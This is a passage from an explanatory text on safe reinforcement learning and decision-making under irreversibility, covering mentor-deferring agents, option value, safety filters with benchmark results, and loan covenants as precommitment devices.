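1. It draws a world from the list, with more probable worlds more likely to come up, and follows the best policy for that world for a fixed stretch of time.
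2. Before each action, it checks the worlds still on the list. If the advisor would never take that action in one of them, the agent delegates the decision.
3. It updates the probabilities from what it sees, including what the advisor did, and deletes any world whose probability has become very small.

With the two doors, the agent delegates once, the advisor opens the door that gives the reward, and the agent has no regret. In general, the deletions expose the agent to a small risk of error, but without them it would have to keep asking about remote possibilities.

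Let γ be the discount factor per step and H = 1/(1 − γ), roughly the number of steps that matter to the agent. Kosoy proves that regret grows no faster than H^(3/4) and the number of delegations no faster than H^(1/4). For H = 10,000 these powers are 1,000 and 10, but the bounds multiply them by constants that can be very large. With ten possible worlds, two actions and an advisor who picks the best action a tenth of the time, the regret bound is uninformative until H is about 28 million, even if the one constant that Kosoy leaves unspecified is 1.

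The advisor can be bad at the task, even picking at random among safe actions, and the agent can still learn to do much better. Cohen and colleagues propose an agent called Mentee that can also outperform its mentor and does not need a finite list of worlds. Mentee is more likely to hand control to the mentor when it expects to learn more by watching. The rest of the time it maximises expected reward according to its own beliefs. Its chance of deferring goes to zero over time, and its expected future reward eventually at least matches what the mentor would earn from the same position.

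Mentee was tested on a ten-by-ten grid in which an agent that entered a trap lost 30 points on every step from then on. The mentor knew where the traps were but otherwise moved at random. Mentee deferred to the mentor on about 7% of steps and, averaged over 20 runs, scored higher than both the mentor and three agents that explored for themselves. Its guarantee is weaker than this result may suggest, because Mentee can still destroy itself when acting on its own beliefs, and the guarantee only compares it with a mentor starting from wherever Mentee has ended up.

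Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, consider only survival. The payoff in each round is the probability of avoiding catastrophe in that round, so the product of the payoffs is the chance of surviving every round. The agent never sees the payoffs and learns only by asking what a mentor would do. Regret is the mentor's chance of surviving every round minus the agent's. The aim is for regret to approach zero as the number of rounds grows, while the agent asks for help in an ever smaller share of them.

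To make this possible, they assume that advice carries over to similar situations. Each situation is a point in n-dimensional space, and using the mentor's advice from a point at distance d adds at most L × d to the danger, for some constant L. Even so, an agent that asks for advice in a shrinking share of rounds can be almost certain to cause a catastrophe that its mentor would have avoided. Suppose the situations lie on a line divided into 10,000 sections, each with its own correct action, and advice about one section doesn't reveal the correct action in any other. An agent that asks 1,000 questions in a million rounds has to guess in at least 9,000 sections. If L is 1, a wrong guess adds an average danger of only one in 40,000 per round, but the agent's chance of surviving all million rounds is about one in 77,000.

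So the mentor's behaviour must also follow a pattern the agent can learn. Plaut and colleagues assume that the mentor's policy belongs to a known class of policies simple enough to learn when mistakes are harmless. Their algorithm keeps a weight on each candidate policy in a finite approximation of that class.

1. In some rounds, chosen at random, it asks the mentor and lowers the weight of every policy that would have acted differently.
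2. In the others, it draws a policy according to the weights and looks up the action that policy recommends.
3. It then finds the most similar past situation in which it asked for help because it was on unfamiliar ground and the mentor took that action. If even that one is too different, it asks again. Otherwise it acts.

The weights make mistakes rare, and the similarity check keeps each one small. Over T rounds in n dimensions, regret shrinks roughly in proportion to T^(−1/(2n+1)), while the number of questions grows as T^((4n+1)/(4n+2)). For one dimension and a million rounds, these expressions come to 0.01 and 100,000, leaving out constants and logarithms.

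The 2025 paper extends the method to agents that have to earn rewards as well as survive. It compares the agent with a mentor who starts in the same place but acts in a separate run, so an agent that falls into the pit while its mentor reaches the room with the rewards has a regret of nearly T. The agent's guarantee against catastrophe holds for any definition of catastrophe that satisfies the similarity assumption. If the mentor tends to reach some good state, failing to reach it can count as the catastrophe, so the agent must reach it nearly as often. Regret and the number of questions both grow as T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)), ignoring constants and logarithms. The table shows the resulting number of questions.

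| Dimensions | Share of a million rounds with a question | Rounds before the share falls to 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3% | 10⁸ |
| 2 | 10% | 10¹² |
| 5 | 32% | 10²⁴ |
| 10 | 53% | 10⁴⁴ |

The agent has to ask so many questions because it must cover the whole space with examples. Plaut and colleagues say the algorithm is not ready for practical use, and suggest that collecting a set of examples in advance could considerably reduce the number of questions. The method also needs a perfect measure of how familiar a situation is, which nobody knows how to build. Unlike Kosoy's agent, theirs is not guaranteed to outperform a mediocre mentor.

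A person can undo some mistakes that an agent cannot. Xie, Tajwar and colleagues (2022), in *When to Ask for Help*, give the example of a robot arm that pushes an object off a table and cannot retrieve it. Their algorithm learns to recognise and avoid such states, and asks a person for help if the robot enters one anyway. In simulated control tasks, it needed less practice and fewer interventions than earlier methods. But it learned partly from accidents that someone could put right, and an agent cannot learn this way from a mistake that nobody can undo.

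### What a ban contributes

Kosoy concludes that an agent can avoid traps only with prior knowledge, which people can either write down formally or supply while the agent works. A ban is written down, so it doesn't require a mentor to be available, but it can't account for situations its author did not foresee.

Suppose now that the corridor gives 0.4 points per round, so staying there is a real alternative. The agent has 1,000 rounds and does not know which door gives points.

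| What the agent does | Expected points |
|---|---|
| Opens a door at random | 500 |
| Stays in the corridor because of a ban on both doors | 400 |
| Obeys a ban on one door whose author is right 50% of the time | 500 |
| Obeys a ban on one door whose author is right 80% of the time | 800 |
| Obeys a ban on one door whose author is right 30% of the time | 300 |

The value of a ban on one door depends entirely on what its author knows. If the author is right 80% of the time, the ban adds 300 points, the same as giving the agent the author's information without a ban. If the author is guessing, the ban adds nothing. If the author is usually wrong, the ban does harm, although an agent that knew this could open the forbidden door and expect 700 points.

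The ban on both doors guarantees survival, but it also rules out the rewarding door, so the agent scores 100 points less on average than it would by guessing at random. If the corridor gave more than half a point, an agent maximising expected value would stay there without a ban. An agent that obeys the ban also never discovers how many points it is giving up, because it learns nothing about the doors even after 1,000 rounds in the corridor.

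### The value of waiting for news

The agent in the corridor learns nothing by waiting. Economists have studied decisions where information arrives during the wait, most often decisions about whether to build on wild land. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, and Henry (1974), in *Option Values in the Economics of Irreplaceable Assets*, showed that keeping an irreversible choice open in such cases has a value of its own. This value does not depend on a dislike of risk, so someone who cares only about expected value should count it too.

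For example, suppose a government can dam a valley now or in ten years. A dam built now earns $5 million in the first decade. In the second decade, a dam will be worth either $30 million more than the wild valley or $20 million less, with equal probability, and the government will find out which just before that decade begins. The figures below are averages in millions of dollars, without discounting.

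| Plan | First decade | Second decade | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Build now | 5 | 5 | 10 |
| Commit now to building in ten years | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Wait, and build only if the news is good | 0 | 15 | 15 |
| Never build | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A government that overlooked the coming news would value building now at 10 and waiting at 5, so it would build. Waiting for the news is worth 15. The quasi-option value is the difference between waiting with the news and waiting without it, which is 15 − 5 = 10. *On option values in environmental and resource economics* (Traeger, 2014) explains that this is the value of learning for someone who has preserved the valley. In the literature on business investment, the option value is the net gain from preserving the valley instead of building now, which is 15 − 10 = 5.

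OECD guidance on cost–benefit analysis lists three conditions that must all hold for delay to be worthwhile: uncertainty, irreversibility and a chance to learn more. Irreversibility alone is therefore not a reason to wait. If the government expected to learn nothing more, its best plan would be to build the dam at once, even though the dam is permanent.

The effect of a ban in this example also depends on when it ends. Forbidding the dam for ten years raises the total from 10 to 15 if the government would otherwise build now. Forbidding it forever lowers the total to zero, because the option is valuable only if the government can eventually use it. This argument therefore supports a permanent survival constraint only if further information could never make the forbidden action worthwhile.

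### When better information calls for less caution

Many commitments are a matter of degree, unlike the choice of whether to build a dam. Hanemann (1989), in *Information and the concept of option value*, notes that some of the conclusions about all-or-nothing choices need to change for such commitments. Epstein (1980), in *Decision Making and the Temporal Resolution of Uncertainty*, provides a general test for how the prospect of better information affects the optimal size of the first commitment. Let V(x, π) be the best expected payoff from the second period on, where x is the size of the first commitment and π describes the decision-maker's beliefs. The prospect of better information makes a smaller commitment optimal if the slope of V with respect to x is a concave function of π, and a larger one optimal if the slope is convex. If the slope is neither, the effect can go either way.

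Suppose a ship's crew has 12 kg of food for three days, and eating is irreversible. There is an even chance that a supply ship will arrive before the third day and make any leftovers useless. The crew may or may not get a radio message on the second morning saying whether the ship is coming. The table shows how much the crew should eat on the first day, depending on the utility it gets from eating c kg in a day.

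| Utility of eating c kg in a day | No message | Message on the second morning |
|---|---|---|
| √c | 5.33 kg | 4.88 kg |
| ln c | 4.80 kg | 4.80 kg |
| −1/c | 4.43 kg | 4.65 kg |

Expecting the message gives the crew a reason to eat less today, because the message will help it divide its remaining food sensibly, which makes saved food more useful. It also gives the crew a reason to eat more, because there is less need to save extra in case the ship doesn't come. The second reason outweighs the first for a crew in the bottom row, which particularly dislikes uneven rations, so that crew eats more today.

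Economists measure this attitude by the elasticity of intertemporal substitution, which is low for people who want to consume evenly over time. *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* shows that the usual case for caution fails when this elasticity is low and holds when information is worth more to someone who has kept more flexibility. The crew's situation fits both findings. In the top row, the message is worth more when the crew has more food left, and in the bottom row it is worth less.

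### Pricing the option instead of forbidding the act

Bernanke (1980), in *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Cyclical Investment*, gives a rule for business investment that doesn't require a ban. A firm should invest now only if the cost of deferring exceeds the expected value of the information it would gain by waiting. Deferring the dam costs $5 million in first-decade income but provides information worth $10 million, so the government should wait. If the dam earned $12 million in the first decade, building now would be worth $17 million and waiting $15 million, so the government should build, and a ten-year ban would cost it $2 million.

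A $10 million charge for building early leads even a government that ignores the value of learning to the right choice in both cases. If early income is $5 million, building now is worth $0 after the charge, compared with $5 million for committing to build later. If early income is $12 million, building now is worth $7 million, compared with the same $5 million. A government that already counts the value of learning doesn't need the charge or the ban.

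An agent in the corridor can make the same kind of calculation. If a reliable note identifying the paying door will arrive after k rounds, waiting for it is worth 0.4k + (1,000 − k) points, which is better than a random guess when k is below about 833. If a mentor could identify the door at once, the answer would be worth up to 500 points. An agent that considers waiting and asking, and values them correctly, chooses either one whenever it is best. A ban then cannot raise the agent's expected return, by the smaller-set argument.

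Valuing them correctly is the hard part, because the agent needs a list of possible worlds that includes one close to the real world, and sensible probabilities for each. Plaut and colleagues avoided this approach in their 2024 paper because the calculations become unmanageable in complex environments.

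## Hard limits in reinforcement learning: what the theorems and experiments show

An agent that could correctly value waiting, asking and keeping out of danger would need no rules about them. Engineers who train robots rarely have such an agent, so many put a separate component, called a safety filter, between the learning program and the world. The filter checks every action the program proposes and replaces any that could lead to failure. Filters do not always lower performance, although many engineers expect them to. A proof shows that, under certain conditions, a filter reduces performance no more than the safety requirement itself does, and some filtered agents have earned higher returns than unfiltered ones. In other experiments, agents with safety limits earned less than half the returns of agents without them.

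### How a filter decides

A car heading straight for a wall at 2 metres per second, with brakes that slow it by 1 metre per second every second, needs 2 metres to stop. If the wall is 1.5 metres away, the car is still undamaged but a crash is certain, so a filter has to start braking while the wall is at least 2 metres away.

1. Before the car sets off, the designer finds the viability kernel, the set of states from which the car can still avoid failure forever. At speed v, this car is in the set if the wall is at least v²/2 metres away.
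2. Ten times a second, say, the program proposes an action and the filter works out where it could lead. If every possible next state is in the set, the filter lets the action through.
3. Otherwise the filter substitutes a fallback action that keeps the car in the set. Here the fallback is full braking.

Suppose the wall is 2.3 metres away and the program proposes to speed up by 1 metre per second every second. A tenth of a second later the car would be 2.095 metres from the wall and would need 2.205 metres to stop, so the filter brakes instead. If the program proposes to coast, the car would be 2.1 metres away and would need 2 metres to stop, so the filter does nothing.

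Finding the set is the hard part. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) reports that the exact method becomes impractical when more than six continuous variables describe the state, and a simulated car with sensors has dozens. Designers of larger systems therefore have to approximate. Some train a neural network to estimate how safe each state is. Others simulate the proposed action followed by the fallback, and allow the action only if the simulation ends in a state known to be safe.

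Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO), a well-known method from 2017, has no such check. It adjusts the whole policy in small steps to raise reward while keeping average damage within a limit, so a single run can still far exceed that limit. Castellano, Min and colleagues (2021), in *Reinforcement Learning with Almost Sure Constraints*, illustrate this with a task that has two actions. Going left earns one point and does one unit of damage, and going right ends the run. If damage must never exceed five units, the best policy goes left five times and then right. When the limit applies only to average damage, the best policy that looks only at the current state goes left with probability 5/6 at each step. Both policies earn five points on average, but the second does more than five units of damage in a third of all runs and more than ten in 13%.

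### What the theorem guarantees

Oh and colleagues consider an agent that must have exactly zero probability of ever failing and wants the highest expected discounted reward. Besides some technical conditions, they make these assumptions:

- At least one state is safe in the sense above, and every training run starts in such a state.
- The rewards are bounded, and neither they nor the effects of actions change over time.
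- The filter is perfect, meaning that it never lets an unsafe action through and never alters a safe one.

They then prove that the agent never fails, even while it is learning. They also prove that any learning algorithm guaranteed to converge in ordinary environments of this kind converges behind the filter too, and that a policy whose value is within some margin ε of the best achievable behind the filter is also within ε of the best safe policy's value.

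The last claim follows from a short argument. Write φ(s, a) for the action that comes out of the filter when the program proposes action a in state s, and V for the value of the next state s′. Then

max over all actions a of { r(s, φ(s, a)) + γ E[V(s′)] } = max over safe actions a of { r(s, a) + γ E[V(s′)] },

because φ(s, a) runs through exactly the safe actions as a runs through all of them. The left side determines the best value behind the filter and the right side the best value for a safe agent, so the two are equal. If the filter also blocked some safe actions, the left side would cover fewer options and could be smaller.

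The theorem shows that, in Oh and colleagues' set-up, a program that doesn't know about its filter still learns in the long run to work around the corrections, rather than getting stuck proposing forbidden actions. It treats the filter as part of the world and learns what follows from each proposal, just as it would learn that pushing against a wall gets it nowhere.

But the theorem compares the filtered agent with the best safe policy, and a policy that takes risks may earn more. With a discount factor of 0.9 per trip, a perfect filter leads the delivery robot to take the safe route. No safe policy does better, as the theorem guarantees, but the route through the crowd is worth 17 points more. Oh and colleagues call it a misconception that "enforcing safety inevitably limits the agent's attainable performance". Their proof shows that the filter adds no loss beyond that of excluding unsafe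 policies. It doesn't refute the quoted claim for agents whose best policy is unsafe, since the smaller-set argument still applies to them.

The theorem holds even if a tiny risk on the safe route makes a perfect filter keep the robot in the depot, where it earns nothing.

### A car inside a wall

Oh and colleagues tested filters on a simulated car from Safety Gymnasium, a standard set of research tasks. In the Goal task, the car earns points for getting closer to a target and a bonus for reaching it, while avoiding four pillars and a surrounding wall. In the Circle task, it earns points for driving fast along a circle inside a square wall.

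They built two filters from the same learned fallback policy. The value-based filter uses a neural network to estimate whether the current state is safe. The rollout-based filter simulates the proposed action followed by up to 100 steps of the fallback, and allows the action only if the simulated car nearly stops without hitting anything. They trained the filtered cars, and an unfiltered one for comparison, with soft actor-critic, a widely used learning algorithm, and trained a fourth car with CPO. Each method had five runs, of 100,000 steps on Goal and 150,000 on Circle.

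| Method | Return on Goal | Return on Circle | Violations in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rollout-based filter | Similar to no filter | Clearly the highest | None |
| Value-based filter | Similar to no filter | Similar to no filter | Some, but fewer than without a filter |
| No filter | Similar to both filters | Below the rollout-based filter | Second most on Goal, most on Circle |
| CPO | Much lower | Very low | Most on Goal, second most on Circle |

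With much longer training, CPO caught up with the others on Goal and with the unfiltered car on Circle. There were only five runs, but the results varied little between them, except for CPO's.

The unfiltered car still had a reason to learn to avoid the wall. Breaking a rule ended its episode, so it lost all the reward it could still have earned, much as a destroyed robot does. Its violations became rarer as training went on. It could also have followed any policy the filtered car followed and earned the same return, so its lower return on Circle reflects poor learning rather than a lack of good options.

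Oh and colleagues offer an explanation that fits both results, though they call it only plausible and did not test it separately. Driving faster around the circle earns more, but it also makes the car more likely to hit the wall while it is still learning. A filter removes the attempts that would hit the wall, so the car spends more of its training on driving that could work. On Goal, the shortest path often avoids the obstacles anyway, so the filter has less to remove.

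The faster learning also leaves out the time needed to build the filter. According to the appendix to the extended version, *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025), the fallback policy was trained for 2 million steps, 20 times the budget for Goal and 13 times that for Circle. The count of zero violations likewise covers only the later training of the car. A filter can serve many tasks if the dynamics and the forbidden states stay the same, and over 20 tasks the fallback policy's training would average 100,000 steps per task. For a single task, training the fallback policy takes far more steps than the filter saves. The appendix also reports that Oh and colleagues tried several thresholds for the value-based filter and kept those with the highest return and fewest violations, but ran CPO exactly as released. This somewhat favours their filter over CPO, but doesn't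 affect the rollout-based filter's lead over the unfiltered car.

### Why a hard limit can shorten the search

Castellano and colleagues give a theoretical reason why learning can be quicker under a hard constraint. To find the safe actions, an agent only has to discover which outcomes are possible, not how likely they are. If every possible outcome of an action has a probability of at least μ, the number of trials needed for each action in each state is at least

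(1/μ) · ln(2S²A/δ),

where S is the number of states, A the number of actions and δ the accepted chance of missing something. With 100 states, four actions, μ = 1% and δ = 5%, that comes to about 1,430 trials.

Learning a policy that earns nearly the maximum takes far more trials than finding the dangers. The number of trials per action grows as 1/((1 − γ)³ε²), where γ is the discount factor and ε is the permitted shortfall. For γ = 0.99 and ε = 1, this is a million, compared with 1/μ = 100 for finding the dangers, ignoring constants and logarithms. Once the agent knows which states and actions are unsafe, it can look for a good policy among the rest, which takes fewer trials and less computation than searching all of them.

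The advantage shrinks as the dangers get rarer. If a fatal outcome has a one-in-a-million chance of occurring, finding it takes about as many trials as finding a good policy. The method also has to try every action in every state, including the fatal ones, so it needs a simulator or some other source of harmless failures. An agent that can learn only from its own life can't use it, for the same reasons that it couldn't solve the two-door problem.

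### Filters that learn from recorded accidents

*Recovery RL* (Thananjeyan, Balakrishna and colleagues, 2020) learns about danger from accidents that people arrange beforehand. In a maze, for instance, they steer a robot into the nearest wall from many starting points. The method uses these records to train one program to estimate the probability of a future violation and another to steer away from danger. When the estimate for a proposed action exceeds a threshold, the second program takes over from a third, which is learning the task.

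The experiments compared Recovery RL with five earlier safe-learning methods and an unconstrained agent on six simulated tasks, and with two of these alternatives on a surgical robot that had to reach a target without touching obstacles. A violation ended the episode, as in the car experiments. Recovery RL had the highest ratio of successes to violations on every task, at 2 to 20 times that of the next best method in simulation and 3 times on the real robot.

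That ratio is a poor measure of returns. Thananjeyan and colleagues add one to each count before dividing, so an agent with 99 successes scores 10 if it has nine violations and 50 if it has only one. In general, the earlier methods completed about as many tasks as Recovery RL, with many more violations. The exception was a task in which the robot had to pull a block out from among others without toppling them. Recovery RL succeeded more often than any other method on this task and had the fewest violations, provided its recovery program planned ahead with a learned model. A simpler recovery program did much worse.

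In tests on the same block-pulling task, performance fell sharply without the recorded accidents. The main experiments used 20,000 recorded steps, but 1,000 were enough. When the recovery program took over, the system stored the resulting experience under the action the task program had proposed, rather than the one the robot carried out. In the same tests, without this relabelling, the task program kept proposing actions without learning what they led to, and the robot rarely succeeded. Oh and colleagues store experience in the same way.

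### Training with the filter and without it

Engineers often add a safety filter only after training, so the program has had no practice with the filter's corrections. It may repeatedly choose actions that would break a limit, and the repeated corrections make a robot jerk. *Safety Filtering While Training* (Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig, 2024) studied this problem with a simulated drone that had to fly a figure of eight in five seconds.

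Their filter looked 20 steps ahead and made the smallest change that would keep the drone within its limits. In training, they also subtracted a penalty from the reward, proportional to the square of each correction, and started every run from a state the filter could handle. The drone earned up to one point per step for staying close to the set path, and a perfect flight would have scored 250. But the limits on its position were 5% tighter than the path, so it could not fly the path exactly without breaking them.

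| How the drone trained | Return with the filter on | Return with the filter off | Training steps that broke a limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| No filter, no penalty | 200.2 | 222.1 | 82.8% |
| No filter, violation penalty of 0.01 | 208.3 | 229.0 | 78.0% |
| No filter, violation penalty of 0.1 | 210.3 | 222.2 | 67.0% |
| Filter, correction penalty of 1 | 214.1 | 31.2 | 0.22% |

If the drone must fly with the filter on, training with the filter works best. It beats training with neither a filter nor a penalty by 7%, but it beats training with the best penalty for violations by only 2%, which is small next to a standard deviation of 14 points. When the limits aren't enforced, the best drone scores 229.0, so the limits lower the return by about 6.5%, even for a drone that has learned to fly within them.

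The last row also shows that a program can come to depend on its filter. Its return fell from 214.1 to 31.2 when the filter was turned off. A larger penalty for corrections prevented this drop. At a penalty weight of 10, the drone scored 210.7 with or without the filter, but it still broke the limits when the filter was off.

Drones that trained with the filter and safe starting points needed 2.5 times fewer steps to reach a return of 200. Each step took about five times as long to compute, so they saved no computing time in the simulation. Needing fewer steps would matter on a real drone, where flights are slow and crashes are expensive.

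Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues also flew a real drone five times with each controller, on a longer course with a maximum score of 375. The controller trained with a filter scored 316.1, the one trained with a penalty for violations scored 311.7, and the one trained with neither scored 263.5. The filter was on during all these flights, so the experiment shows which training works best for a drone that flies with a filter, not whether flying with a filter raises or lowers the score.

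### Using a penalty instead of a filter

A designer who has no model of the dangers can penalise failure and train the agent with an ordinary algorithm. Massiani and colleagues proved that a large enough finite penalty can replace a hard constraint when the outcomes of actions are deterministic. But many popular algorithms, including soft actor-critic, also reward an agent for keeping its behaviour somewhat random (entropy regularisation). *Viability of Future Actions* analyses what a penalty achieves under entropy regularisation.

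Such an agent maximises its expected return plus α times its entropy, where entropy measures how random its choices are and α is called the temperature. The best policy chooses action a in state s with probability proportional to exp(q(s, a)/α), where q is the long-term value of the action, including future entropy. This probability is never zero, so no finite penalty rules out an unsafe action completely.

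Suppose an agent has one safe action and one unsafe one, and a penalty makes the unsafe action worth 10 points less than the safe one. The agent chooses the unsafe action about once in 22,000 times at a temperature of 1, but 12% of the time at a temperature of 5. The penalty has to grow with the temperature to keep the unsafe action equally rare.

The paper proves that a finite penalty is still enough if the designer considers only the agent's most likely action in each state. When the penalty is above some threshold, these actions are exactly the ones that the constrained agent would be most likely to choose. Engineers often switch off the randomness after training so that the agent always takes its most likely action. The agent is then safe, though it may have acted unsafely during training.

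The agent's return may still be below that of the best safe policy, because the constrained agent in the comparison also values randomness. In the paper's demonstration, a pendulum earns more reward the closer it leans to 40 degrees, an angle from which its motor cannot bring it back. Agents with a low temperature leaned as far as they could without falling. Those with a higher temperature stayed closer to upright, where they earned less but withstood stronger disturbances. A hopping robot moved more slowly as the temperature rose, and in some training runs it learned to stand still and collect the reward for not falling.

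### Benchmarks where limits cost reward

*CRAX* (Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest recent comparison. It covers plain proximal policy optimization (PPO), which ignores safety, and seven safe-learning methods on eight simulated tasks with three levels of difficulty. Each run lasted 500 million steps, and most results are averages over ten runs. A method counted as safe if its average cost stayed below 25 per episode, which is a limit on average cost rather than a hard constraint.

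PPO exceeded the budget in 21 of the 24 combinations of task and level. In 19 of those 21, every method that stayed within the budget earned less than PPO. The table shows a selection, and its rewards are comparable only within a row.

| Task and level | PPO | Best method within the budget | Share of PPO's reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drive to goals, level 1 | 36.6 | 34.3 | 94% |
| Drive to goals, level 2 | 30.0 | 73.3 | 244% |
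| Drive to goals, level 3 | 25.7 | 56.0 | 218% |
| Push a block, level 1 | 64.5 | 64.3 | Almost 100% |
| Circle, level 1 | 127.0 | 114.5 | 90% |
| Circle, level 3 | 127.5 | 57.7 | 45% |
| Humanoid with a speed limit, level 2 | 5,966 | 1,786 | 30% |
| Spider with most feet off the ground, level 3 | 15.6 | 0.1 | About 1% |

Choosing the best safe method for each row makes the constrained methods look better than they would in practice, because nobody knows in advance which one will do best. PPO-Lagrangian, which adjusts its penalty for cost during training, was the only method to stay within the budget on every task at levels 2 and 3. It earned 16.7 and 7.0 on the two harder levels of the goal-driving task, much less than PPO did.

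Safer driving can't be the only reason that returns more than doubled at those two levels. At level 2, PPOSauté, a method that tells the agent how much of its safety budget is left, exceeded that budget and had a higher average cost than PPO (127 versus 97). Its return was still 61.3, about twice PPO's.

Ordinary settings of the learning algorithm can have effects of this size. In the block-pushing task, Tomilin and colleagues lowered the setting that controls how far PPO-type methods may change their policy in one update. PPO-Lagrangian's reward rose from about 25 to 81 with no change in its cost, surpassing the 64.5 that plain PPO earned with the original setting. They did not report the same adjustment for plain PPO, so a reader comparing only those two scores might credit the constraint with a gain that came from tuning.

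Limits can also make the search harder, the opposite of their effect in Oh and colleagues' Circle task. On the hardest version of a walking task with hazards on the path, agents that trained under the limit from the start became too cautious to use their budget. Agents that first trained without a limit did better. Starting without a limit brought no improvement in the goal-driving task, and in a task where a robot arm had to reach a target, it left all but one of the methods over budget.

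In experiments with other algorithms, agents constrained to be safe have also earned less reward. *Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints* (2026) compares methods that infer the rules from examples of good behaviour. In one Safety Gymnasium task, its method earned 46% as much reward as unconstrained soft actor-critic. One earlier method did about as well, and the others earned less than half as much as these two.

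### Permissiveness, accuracy and the place of the reward

These experiments differ in what happens after a violation. In the car experiments and in those on Recovery RL, a violation ended the episode, so the unconstrained agent lost future reward by being careless. In CRAX, an agent that drives through a hazard normally continues and keeps earning reward. The violation is recorded separately, and avoiding it brings no reward in itself. A limit is much more likely to raise returns when violations end the episode.

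How much a filter or limit reduces returns depends on how permissive it is. When Tomilin and colleagues tightened PPO-Lagrangian's budget from 25 to 15, reward fell in every task, and by considerably more than it rose when they loosened the budget from 25 to 35. A limit can also be tighter than its designer intends. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference* (2026) compares four methods, one of which learned to estimate danger from whole stretches of behaviour and overestimated it. That method had the lowest safety cost of the four and also the lowest return.

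Filters can also err by letting danger through, and which kind of error does more harm depends on the horizon. Suppose the delivery robot always proposes the route through the crowd. A perfect filter sends it the safe way every time, which earns 80 points a trip. An overcautious filter needlessly cancels one trip in ten and sends the robot the safe way on the rest, which lowers the average to 72. A leaky filter lets one crowd trip in ten through, so the robot averages 80.9 points a trip but has a 0.1% chance of being destroyed on each one.

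| Trips available | Perfect filter | Overcautious filter | Leaky filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 4,000 | 3,600 | 3,948 |
| 240 | 19,200 | 17,280 | 17,272 |
| 1,000 | 80,000 | 72,000 | 51,160 |

The leaky filter earns more than the overcautious one for the first 238 trips and less from then on.

Accuracy is harder to achieve outside a simulation. The rollout-based filter that recorded no violations could test each action in a simulator of the same simulated car. The filter for the real drone had to rely on an approximate model. The model's largest errors were so big that Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues designed the filter for errors up to three standard deviations above the average instead of for the worst they had seen. They also softened the limits so that the filter could always find a solution. They suspect that the filter was more conservative on the real drone than in the first simulation.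 A designer who cannot improve the model has to choose between more false alarms and more missed dangers.

Even a perfect filter cannot recover reward that is available only in forbidden states, as the two Circle tasks show. In Oh and colleagues' version, the circle lies inside the wall, so the car can earn the maximum without touching the wall, and the filter helps it learn to do so. In the hardest version in CRAX, the circle that earns the most reward lies outside the permitted area, and plain PPO spent an entire recorded episode outside that area. An agent that obeys the rule has to drive a tighter loop and would earn less however long it trained, because the reward for a given speed falls by a third when the loop is half a unit away from the target radius.

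## When owners, lenders and outsiders share the losses

Lenders and customers consider what an agent can do before they decide how to deal with it, so a limit can raise the returns even of an agent that never makes a mistake. This effect was absent from the filter experiments, whose simulated worlds did not respond to an agent's limits.

### A loan that only a restricted borrower can get

Suppose a borrower with no money needs $100 for one of two projects. The safe project returns $120. The risky one is equally likely to return $170 or nothing, so it returns $85 on average, a loss of $15. Any lender will provide the $100 if it expects to get $100 back on average.

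With a debt of $100, the safe project leaves the borrower $20. The risky project leaves $70 half the time and nothing otherwise, an average of $35. The borrower therefore prefers the risky project, and the lender would get back only $50 on average. Charging more does not help. If the debt is D, the borrower prefers the safe project only when

120 − D ≥ ½ (170 − D),

which means D can be at most $70. With any larger debt the borrower gambles, and the gamble cannot pay the lender more than $85 on average. No lender lends, and the borrower earns nothing.

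If a binding ban rules out the risky project, the lender is sure to get its $100 and the borrower keeps $20. The smaller-set argument still holds, because the ban would have cut the borrower's expected profit from $35 to $20 if the lender had already handed over the money. The ban helps the borrower because the lender sees it before deciding whether to lend. A borrower who merely intends to choose the safe project can't get the loan, because the risky project would give the borrower a higher expected profit once the money arrived.

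A borrower with some assets doesn't need the ban. If the borrower puts in $30 and borrows only $70, the two projects are equally attractive, and with slightly more of the borrower's own money the safe one is better. Collateral of $30 has the same effect. A fine for failure doesn't deter a borrower with no assets, because there is nothing to collect after a failure. A charge on success does, because if the lender takes $30 of any return above $120, the risky project's average profit to the borrower falls to $20.

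### Who pays for the temptation to gamble

Jensen and Meckling (1976), in *Agency costs and the theory of the firm*, analyse this conflict between owners and lenders. An owner who borrows for a safe project and then switches to a riskier one keeps most of the gains, while the lenders bear most of the losses. They compare this to playing poker with borrowed money when the player can lose only a small stake. Lenders who foresee the switch pay less for the owner's debt, so the owner bears the cost of the temptation to switch and gains from anything that removes it.

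Suppose the risky project returns $220 or nothing, an average of $110. A lender will now finance it in exchange for a debt of $200, which leaves the borrower $10 on average. A ban would raise this to $20. The $10 gain is the difference between the two projects' average returns, and Jensen and Meckling show that an owner should be willing to pay up to that difference to guarantee the safe choice.

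Lenders write restrictions, called covenants, into their contracts. These may limit dividends or further borrowing, or require the firm to keep a minimum amount of working capital. Jensen and Meckling point out that complete protection would need rules for almost every part of the business, and that some of these rules would block good decisions. Suppose the borrower in the first example finds a third project, which returns $160 or $90 with equal chance, an average of $125. A lender will finance it for a debt of $110, which leaves the borrower $25 on average. A covenant against the original gamble would permit this project, but a rule against any chance of default would forbid it and leave the borrower with $20.

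Nini, Smith and Sufi (2009), in *Creditor control rights and firm investment policy*, found that 32% of a large sample of credit agreements between banks and public companies explicitly restricted the company's capital spending. These restrictions were more common when the borrower's credit quality had worsened, which fits the theory, since a firm with little left to lose has more reason to gamble.

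A breach of a covenant lets the lender demand immediate repayment even if the firm has made every payment on time, as Chicago Booth's *Lenders in Charge* explains. A later study by Nini, Smith and Sufi, *Creditor Control Rights, Corporate Governance, and Firm Value*, reports that after a breach firms spent less on acquisitions and equipment, paid less to shareholders and replaced their chief executives more often. Their operating results and share prices then improved. Nini and colleagues conclude that lenders' actions raised the value of the average firm in breach, though some firms in trouble would presumably have recovered anyway. The higher share prices suggest that lenders corrected managers whose decisions served their own shareholders poorly. This benefit differs from the one in the loan example, where the owner gains when the lender agrees to lend.

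### What makes a ban credible

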